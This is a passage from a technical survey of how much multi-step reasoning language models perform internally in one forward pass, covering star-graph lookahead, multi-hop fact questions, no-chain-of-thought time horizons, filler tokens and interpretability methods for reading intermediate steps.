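The researchers therefore built a balanced training set, with equal numbers of problems at every depth and no helpful shortcuts. After training on 883 million examples up to 20 steps deep, the same kind of network was nearly perfect on all their test graphs. A network trained on depths of up to 12 steps also solved problems of 13 and 14 steps, but no deeper ones. So a small transformer can look well over ten steps ahead in one forward pass if its training also includes shorter problems. However, these networks used unmasked attention, like the network in Ma and Sojoudi's proof.

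Saparov and colleagues identified the method by changing attention weights one at a time and noting which changes affected the answer. They then altered the names and positions of nodes in the input to see what information each important weight depended on. In almost all the examples they analysed, the trained networks joined up the path by merging. They did not find this when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network. The merges were often smaller than they could have been, so the reach did not always double. The researchers think this is why the network trained on up to 12 steps failed beyond 14.

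The analysis is weaker evidence that the networks compare branches. An example counted as explained if merges connected every node on the correct path to the final answer. This test doesn't require the network to have followed the wrong branches or rejected them because of where they led. Saparov and colleagues also say that the networks may use other methods or rules of thumb alongside merging.

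In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), Wang, Nichani and colleagues explain mathematically why training on short problems helps. They study a task in which a model follows a series of look-ups, alternating between tables stored in its weights and tables in its input. Four layers are enough for eight pairs of look-ups, because the model can join them two at a time, then four at a time. But if training includes only the longest series, a broad class of learning methods, used as a stand-in for ordinary training, needs an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with the length of the series. If training also includes series of one, two and four pairs, the amount needed grows far more slowly, because a model that has learned to join two pairs can reuse the result to join four.

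Training on problems that are too hard can also lead a model to learn a shortcut instead of the proper method. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers to tell whether two nodes in a random graph are connected, and the networks became almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But they failed nearly every time on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, even though no path in these graphs is longer than nine steps, which two layers can handle in theory. Too many of the training graphs had contained longer paths, which rewarded the networks for guessing that two nodes are connected when both have many edges. When the researchers removed the graphs with longer paths, the networks learned the proper method.

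Saparov and colleagues found that networks had more trouble learning to search larger graphs, and that enlarging the network did not solve the problem. For each graph size, they trained an eight-layer network 14 times from different random starting weights. The share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training. They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, though they accept that much larger models might behave differently. Their networks were tiny compared with language models and had no prior training.

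When the model wrote out its search step by step, three layers were enough to learn the search at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Writing out the steps means the model doesn't have to look as far ahead, but the model still has to find the right edge in a long list and keep track of which nodes it has visited.

### Finding the method without easier cases

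In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu and colleagues trained each model on star graphs of a single depth, so it had to find a complete method without shorter problems to build on. The model had to output only the first node of the correct branch, not the later nodes, which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had predicted with a shortcut.

Guessing is more successful when there are fewer branches, so Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a measure of skill. With b branches, it is

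$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/b}{1 - 1/b}$$

A skill of 0 matches guessing, and 1 is perfect. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The researchers tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They credited a model with a given depth if, for at least one of these branch counts, it beat guessing by a margin that a guesser would reach no more than once in 100,000 attempts. The depths below therefore mark where models show some ability, which may not be close to reliable.

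| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The researchers turned off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning, so it had to answer at once. Without examples in the prompt, it reached only five steps. With examples, its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, so it was making many mistakes before it reached its limit.

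The small transformer learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which is no better than guessing. Then it either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs without improving on new ones. It did not learn to look four steps ahead even with 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or wider vectors. The fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages, and when they failed, it was always in the second.

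The number of nodes does not explain these failures. Fine-tuned GPT-4o solved a graph with ten branches of three nodes each (31 nodes including the start) but not one with two branches of six (13 nodes). Larger models solved graphs with many more branches than the small transformer did, but only a step or two deeper.

The exact ceilings are less certain than the overall pattern. At five steps, fine-tuned GPT-4o was nearly perfect with two, three, five and ten branches, but no better than guessing with four. Qwen 3-32B succeeded only with four and five branches. Four branches shouldn't be harder than both three and five, so luck in training probably affected the results. The models also had different amounts of training data, with only 100 graphs per setting for GPT-4o and between 2,000 and 10,000 for the open models.

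The researchers also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on only 100 graphs per setting. With ten branches, guessing is right 10% of the time, but a model had to be right at least 26% of the time to count as better than guessing. GPT-5.4 might therefore have some weak ability to look eight steps ahead that the test missed.

GPT-5.4's seven steps also measure something different from the fine-tuned models' five. The fine-tuned models had to find a method for the depth they trained on, but GPT-5.4 may have already learned to follow links from shorter and longer problems in its earlier training, with the prompt only showing it what to do. Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower limit on what GPT-5.4 could discover, because fine-tuning the other models they tested worked at least as well as giving them examples in the prompt.

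### How far a learned method carries

Models could sometimes learn a method from short problems and apply it to problems too long for them to learn it from. Xu and colleagues trained language models on five-step graphs, and the best models beat guessing on graphs of up to eight steps. No model beat guessing when trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps.

Attention patterns suggest that the small transformer traces the path back from the goal. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the final token's attention to the edges fell on the correct branch. On a graph with four branches, evenly spread attention would put a quarter there. The correct branch's share was close to even where the transformer failed, but much higher where it succeeded with three or more branches. On graphs with four or five branches, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers to edges progressively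 nearer the start.

With only two branches, this pattern was absent even though the transformer solved the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest that the transformer may follow one branch and choose the other if the first doesn't lead to the goal. That would be closer to search than tracing back is, because the choice would depend on the result of following the first branch. But their only evidence for this is the missing pattern. They did not test the explanation by changing attention weights, and they measured only the final token, so they would have missed merging at other positions.

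The language models' mistakes fit the tracing explanation. In an on-path error, the model picks a node on the right branch but too close to the goal, such as B or C instead of A in the graph at the start of this section. A model that guesses would usually name a neighbour of the start, such as P. On-path errors made up 95% of fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B's mistakes, as expected if it traced the path back from the goal but stopped too soon. It can't simply have learned to go back a fixed number of nodes, because the fine-tuned models were nearly perfect on shorter branches than they had trained on.

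On-path errors were less common in more capable models, which Xu and colleagues suggest may learn several methods at once. These errors also explain why some models scored below guessing on long branches, since a guesser names a node next to the start, which is sometimes the right one.

Models have little trouble with long paths if they can write down each step. Xu and colleagues trained language models to write the path back from the goal, and the models solved 20-step star graphs almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues found that models had difficulty with written depth-first search, which requires choosing among branches and remembering which ones have been tried, whereas tracing a star graph backwards never involves a choice.

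Xu and colleagues then gradually removed the written steps during training, so the small transformer had to do more of the steps internally. With two branches, it solved six steps without writing anything, twice its previous limit. With three or more branches, it still failed at four steps.

*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) gives stronger evidence that training on final answers leaves capacity unused. Its experiments use the same task, but add a row of dots after the prompt and train the model so that a simple predictor can read each intermediate step from its activations at the dots. At test time the predictor is removed and the model outputs only the answer. Models trained this way solved several times more steps than models trained on answers alone, even when those models also had the dots. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, meaningless tokens like these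 add width but not depth, so the layers must already have been sufficient for the extra steps.

### From star graphs to ordinary tasks

Star graphs are unusual because a partly correct method earns no credit, but Xu and colleagues argue that failure on such a clean task reveals a basic weakness of training on answers alone. They acknowledge that tasks such as proving theorems and writing programs often contain hints that could make the correct method easier to find.

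Ordinary text also mixes short and long problems, as Saparov and colleagues' balanced training set did. A language model might learn to join two facts from one passage and four from another, so the limits found in models trained at a single depth could underestimate what models can learn from ordinary training. But hints in the text can also lead a model to learn less lookahead, if they let it do well without looking ahead.

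*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) found a shortcut of this kind in a model trained to write out its reasoning on graph problems. The model tended to choose its first step based on how many edges enter and leave each node, preferring nodes with relatively few incoming edges. When the researchers changed which first step was correct without changing any edge counts, the model's choices and final answers became much less or much more accurate. Models that reasoned in vectors relied less on edge counts, and their activations contained information that a search would need.

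The shape of the graph also matters. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned almost perfectly which nodes were connected in grids, but struggled with sets of separate chains. The proposed explanation is that a network can represent a grid's nodes as positions in a simple space and use those positions to determine whether a path exists. If so, the network can answer correctly about two distant nodes in a grid without following a path between them, so the distance is weak evidence of how far it looked ahead.

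The work in one step also varies. Following an edge in a graph takes a single lookup, but looking one move further in chess requires working out how the position has changed. Leela's policy network has 15 layers and seemed to be near its limit at the seventh move. We can't convert either figure into a number of words or sentences that a language model could plan, because one forward pass may determine a distant ending without computing the text in between.

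No star-graph scores appear to have been published for the stronger models released since GPT-5.4 (March 2026), but results on other tasks suggest that GPT-5.4's seven steps may already be out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems and four-digit multiplication without written reasoning. GPT-5.2 solved 23.2% of the arithmetic problems and 33.2% of the multiplications, while GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% and 98.5%. The researchers could not fix the opening words of these two models' answers, so the scores may be affected by which responses could be used. A model can also compute many of a multiplication's partial products in parallel, so GPT-5.5's high score on that task doesn't show that it can follow a longer chain of dependent steps.

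## Multi-hop questions: chains of facts inside one forward pass

A model can compute the parts of a multiplication side by side, but a question that chains facts together has to go in order. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas, which the question never names, the bridge entity. If r₁ stands for "the state containing" and r₂ for "the capital of", the answer is

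$$r_2(r_1(\text{Dallas})) = r_2(\text{Texas}) = \text{Austin}$$

A model that has to answer immediately must either work out the bridge entity in its activations or answer without it. It could answer without it if its training text often mentioned Dallas, capitals and Austin together.

On the usual account, early layers find the bridge entity and later layers apply the second relation to it. This would be latent reasoning, meaning that the model computes intermediate steps without writing them out. Search would depend on the same ability, but this wouldn't be search, because Dallas is in one state and that state has one capital, so the model has no alternatives to compare.

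### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together strengthen features for saying "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut to "Austin" that works alongside this route.

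When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. In the Dallas question, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, so the model must have some general way of getting from a state to its capital. In some similar swaps, where the new place wasn't a US state, the researchers had to activate the features more strongly.

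### Second hops that come too late

The Dallas question is a single case, but Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had already looked for the same two steps in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 questions (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024). One question was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

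The first-hop test used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model represented Stevie Wonder at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". The representation was stronger than in a prompt about a different song or a different relation about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The second-hop test strengthened the representation and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

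The rates behind these averages varied widely by question type, and up to 23% of the types showed both effects more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason why the second hop fails. They first removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

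They then used a method called Patchscopes, which transplants a vector into another prompt and has the model describe what the vector stands for. If the vector from the end of "the performer of Imagine" makes the model write about John Lennon, it counts as containing the bridge entity. Among correctly answered questions, they could read the bridge entity at that position in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the final answer at the last token in 71% to 86%. On average, the final answer appeared in a later layer than the bridge entity.

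| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Each layer has its own weights, so a model can't use a fact stored only in its early layers if it identifies the bridge entity later. For example, if a model stores the name of Lennon's spouse in layer 8 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12, it would contain both facts but fail to combine them.

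To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions where a model answered correctly about each fact separately but got the combined question wrong. They copied the vector at one position from a later layer into an earlier one and let the forward pass continue from there, so that the early layers could process the later result. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions, depending on the model and the position.

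The researchers counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Still, the result suggests that models often have the knowledge they need but fail because they don't get a second pass through layers they already have.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Models sometimes answer without going through a readable bridge entity. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied the logit lens to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as it solved various two-step tasks. When the model had to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. For "bogus", the steps would be "authentic" and then "auténtico". But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without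 any sign of the director.

The model's accuracy on a task depended only weakly on which route it took. The route depended more on how the model represented the task. The model tended to answer directly if adding one fixed vector to the input's representation gave a result close to the answer's representation. This measure accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. A bridge entity could still be present in a form that the logit lens can't read, though a second decoding method gave similar results.

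Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, also challenge the idea that the hops happen in order. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, they often found the final answer at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity at the subject (Dallas in the example above).

| Hops | Questions | Answer readable before the first bridge entity |
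|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

This shouldn't happen if a model has to find each entity before starting on the next. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects the facts relevant to the question. They compare the early recall to intuition.

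One experiment disturbed activations in the early layers to test whether early guesses affect the answer. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, disturbing the last tokens did more damage than disturbing the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. So the stronger model seems to rely less on early guesses.

The challenge is weaker than it looks from the percentages. In GPT-J, the answers to three- and four-hop questions became readable later, on average, than the first bridge entity. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, where it often produces common countries or cities that may match an answer by chance. After the researchers filtered out unlikely readings, the average order for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B was still inverted, but by less than one layer. Patchscopes also runs the transplanted vector through more layers,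 which could finish a calculation that was incomplete when the vector was taken.

The new account does show that back-patching has more than one explanation. Feeding a late vector into early layers might let the model complete the second hop, or it might only help the model recall the answer by association.

### Facts that the later layers can't use

On either account, knowing both facts isn't enough to answer the question. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model failed a two-step task even though it could do each step separately. On four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). The instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model.

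Researchers can rule out memorised answers by training models on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that models that had learned two such facts in separate documents did no better than chance at combining them without a chain of thought. The models succeeded if both facts appeared in the same document or prompt, or if they had learned one fact in their original training. The researchers also tried to make models store the facts in the right order of layers, and to encourage the first hop. Neither helped, so the order of storage can't be the whole explanation.

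Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a more specific cause in a small eight-layer transformer. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts linking them, and trained the network on every fact individually. They also trained it on two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, and kept the other 5% out of two-hop questions until the test.

The network learned to answer new questions built from facts in the 95%. It also improved on questions where only the first fact came from the other 5%, but stayed near chance when the second fact did.

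The researchers trace this to which layers look up each fact. When the network learns a single fact, such as the capital of Texas, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity isn't available until about layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They learn to do this only for facts that served as the second step during training.

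Two tests support this explanation. A simple linear formula reproduced what the upper layers did almost exactly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. Training the upper layers directly on the missing facts, supplied as vectors instead of tokens, substantially improved results on the failing cases.

Zhang and colleagues address this with a looped network. Its upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the network in effect runs the same four layers twice. The second pass can then retrieve facts from the same layers as the first, which amounts to building back-patching into the network.

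| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Partial success | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

A looped network of the same type, tested on natural-language questions about real facts, scored 79% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and 66% when both facts were. These networks are small and were trained only for this task, and the researchers tried only one repetition.

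### Two and three hops in frontier models

The largest models know so many facts that testers can't easily tell whether a model has combined two of them or seen the answer in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

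*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) controlled for memorised answers by joining unrelated facts. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question takes Alexander Pushkin's age at death as a number n and asks for the state flower of the nth state to join the US. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod.

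Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president", because a model may read them as "Andrew Johnson" without a separate step. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so few of the failures come from not knowing the facts.

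| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with meaningless filler added after the question. Without the filler, their two-hop scores fell to 17% and 46%. Greenblatt couldn't turn off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted an answer as wrong if Gemini returned any reasoning with it. He thinks there is a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

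In another test, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt. With the question and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all of the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Its layers therefore allow at least four look-ups in sequence when the facts are in the prompt. Recalling facts from its weights seems harder, perhaps because each recall takes more layers or because the facts are stored in layers that the model has already passed.

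In another of Greenblatt's comparisons, accuracy fell when a question required one more dependent step. Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, about 86% of the time, but it could name the element whose atomic number was the sum only 7% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

Newer models can chain more facts. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the limit for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly four to five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The author leans towards the view that looping helps greatly with hidden reasoning because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' result, but the scores alone can't show what happens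 inside Astra.

### Questions with branches

These questions have only one correct path, however long the chain. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) reports the result closest to branching. When asked for the first letter of the colour of a common banana, Llama 2 13B represented several colours in its middle layers, including yellow, brown and green. The letters y, b and g then became active to degrees that matched those of their colours.

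The researchers studied this in four open models with 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. They used a linear formula,

$$\vec{A}_2 = Q_2\,\vec{A}_1$$

where A₁ lists how active each of 117 countries is in a given layer, and A₂ lists how active each possible answer is at the end. The table of weights, Q₂, depends on what the question asks about the country, but not on the person. From about two thirds of the way through the models, this formula explained more than half of the variation in the final answers on average. The pattern also held for invented people, for whom the models had no correct answer to remember.

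So the models seem to represent several candidates and, in a simple way, what follows from each, but nothing suggests that they rate the outcomes. Suppose yellow has a weight of 0.4, brown 0.35 and blue 0.25, and each colour passes its weight to its first letter. Then b would get 0.6 and y only 0.4, even though yellow was the strongest colour. The model would be adding up the weights of its candidate answers to one question, whereas a search would prefer a colour because of the letter it led to. Shalev and colleagues also report only correlations, so the colour representations may not cause the letter representations.

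*Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments by Guo and colleagues that add distracting chains of facts to the prompt of a two-hop question. Ordinary pretrained models tended to guess among the plausible answers, but after further training they learned to retrieve the bridge entity and then the answer. Even with the distracting facts, the task doesn't require search, because the question names the starting point and the model can ignore every other chain.

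A test for search would need a question with several correct bridge entities, where the model has to choose among them by comparing a further fact about each. One example is "Of the states that border Texas, which joined the Union last?"

| Candidate | Year it joined |
|---|---|
| Louisiana | 1812 |
| Arkansas | 1836 |
| Oklahoma | 1907 |
| New Mexico | 1912 |

A model could represent all four states, recall the year each joined and pick the latest. It could also associate New Mexico with joining late, so a correct answer would be little evidence that it compared the states. An experimenter would again have to alter a rejected candidate, for example by changing Oklahoma's year inside the model from 1907 to 1950, and see whether the model switched to Oklahoma.

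Nobody appears to have published such a test on facts stored in a language model's weights. A positive result would not by itself show that models search during ordinary writing, because this question defines the candidates, whereas a model continuing a sentence has to generate them.

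## How much frontier models work out without writing it down

Chaining facts about birthdays and US states is only one kind of problem that a model might solve internally, and most of the evidence about circuits comes from small or older models. The most impressive results from the strongest models don't fill this gap, because those models can build on what they have already written. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewrote it so that a computer can check every step) in 30 hours, and a model produces a great deal of text in that time. To find out how much a model can do before it writes anything, researchers have to make it answer immediately.

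### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human time

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought. They used 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and questions related to safety. For each benchmark, they chose prompts and output formats that kept the model from writing any reasoning before its answer.

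The researchers summarised each model's results in one figure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The people may use a calculator, pencil and paper, but not a language model. If a task takes people t minutes, the model's chance of success follows a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}}$$

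where the researchers choose a and b to fit the model's results. The curve passes through 50% where a = b log₂ t, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. With a = 1.6 and b = 1, for illustration, the horizon is about three minutes. Such a model would solve 73% of the tasks that take people a minute and a half, and 27% of those that take six minutes.

GPT-5.5, at the frontier of the models tested, had a horizon of about three minutes. The frontier horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues estimated this interval by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each with a new random sample of benchmarks, questions and model runs. If the trend continues, the horizon will be about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, or under 10 minutes by 2030 at the slow end of the interval. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.5, so the frontier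 horizon is probably already longer than three minutes.

The human times are a weak point. The researchers had measurements for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times. With measured times alone, the doubling time is similar, at 349 days, but the interval runs from 166 to 1,883 days.

As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by how many tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it, taking the shortest successful attempt out of eight. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon has doubled every 437 days. GPT-5.5 may perform fewer steps internally than o3-mini wrote out, because it could already know the answer or have learned a quicker method.

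Part of the growth may come from better recall, since some of the benchmarks test factual knowledge. Ward and colleagues think the horizon still tracks reasoning well, though imperfectly. Having to answer immediately is unusual for models trained to reason in writing, and better prompts might raise their scores. The researchers therefore treat their figures as a lower limit on what models can work out without writing it down. They don't claim that current models hide their reasoning.

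Models have improved faster when they can write out their reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks with written reasoning doubled every 182 days. The trends with and without written reasoning separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning.

The growth in what models can work out without written reasoning probably doesn't come mainly from longer chains of dependent steps. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly, far short of doubling every year. Newer models may instead do more in parallel, waste fewer layers or recognise more kinds of problem.

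### Meaningless text before the answer

A model can sometimes do more without written reasoning if it first processes some meaningless text. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested this on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Better-known contests were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised the answers. It immediately answered 80% to 90% of their problems correctly, and did no better on the easy ones than on the hard ones.

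One of the problems is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle can go with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, and the next with any of three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right without writing down any steps.

Greenblatt's prompt gave ten solved examples, then the problem, then the numbers from 1 to 300, and the model then had to answer. The numbers raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. A row of dots, 300 words of placeholder Latin, or showing the problem five times helped about as much. With five copies, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that, by its own estimate, would take a strong school competitor three to four minutes.

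The benefit varied between models. On randomly generated arithmetic, showing the problem ten times raised Opus 4.5 from 47% to 60% and GPT-5.2 from 25% to 33%, but GPT-4 didn't improve. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 53% to 68% with repeated problems but fell to 32% with filler. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain. Greenblatt warns that all the gains might come from better arithmetic, even on word problems, because arithmetic may limit the models there too.

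Filler tokens can help because each one passes through every layer, which gives the model another position to compute at. These positions come after the question, so they can draw on all of it, whereas a position in the middle of the question can only draw on the words before it. The model can use several filler positions to compute different parts of the problem at the same time.

This makes the computation wider but not deeper. Suppose each arithmetic operation takes ten layers. For (3 × 4) + (5 × 6), a model could compute 12 and 30 at two different positions in the first ten layers and add them in the next ten. But ((3 × 4) + 5) × 6 would take thirty layers, because each operation depends on the one before. Filler doesn't reduce the number of layers needed, because it can't return an intermediate result to the first layer as a written "12" would. This is true even when the model writes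 the filler itself by counting, since the next number is the same whatever the problem.

### What the filler positions contain

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they processed filler. They used questions whose intermediate steps are easy to identify. One task asks for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another asks for a letter in an unstated name, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. A third gives the model everything it needs in the prompt. For example, the model has to find 3da − 79, given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21.

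| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of an unstated name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the extra positions have to draw on the question. When told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

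The researchers used the logit lens to follow the addition of two recalled numbers across the filler tokens. In the example, the 74 for tungsten would be easiest to read at the first few filler tokens, the 6 for carbon at later ones, and the total of 80 in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, it had usually retrieved the facts but failed to add them, since the two recalled numbers were still readable but the total was missing.

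In the example above, the model has to work through a chain of equations, from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Without filler, these values appear one after another at the answer position, from earlier to later layers. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order of layers but spread across the dots. When the model reasons in writing, each value appears just before the model writes it. Filler therefore seems to spread out the ordinary computation of a single forward pass rather than add new steps to it. It may still improve accuracy on a chain this short by giving the model more positions at which to pick out the right equations and carry each value forward reliably.

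To test whether the answer depends on the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues used pairs of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and the same question about someone else. They copied the information that attention can read at the filler positions from one run into the other, changing nothing else. With 100 dots as filler, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. With the equations as filler, copying changed the answer in 35% of pairs but produced the other question's answer in only 6%. The answer therefore depends on the filler positions, but not on them alone.

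A wide, shallow search could also use the extra positions, with a different candidate at each, but these tasks have only one route to the answer, so the model has no alternatives to compare.

### Unspoken words in Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines much stronger models than earlier circuit studies did, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Its Jacobian lens summarises the average effect of a layer's activations on present and later outputs as one matrix for each layer ℓ:

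$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{s\ge t}\; \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

Here h_ℓ(t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and z_s is the final layer's vector at the same or a later position s. Averaging over positions and prompts removes effects specific to one prompt. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual unembedding, which gives a ranked list of words.

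The same method can replace one word's representation with another's. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let c contain the amount of each in the model's vector h. The researchers change h to

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where σ exchanges the two amounts. If h contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it would now contain 1 and 5, and the rest of it would stay the same. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After this swap at every token, it answered "6".

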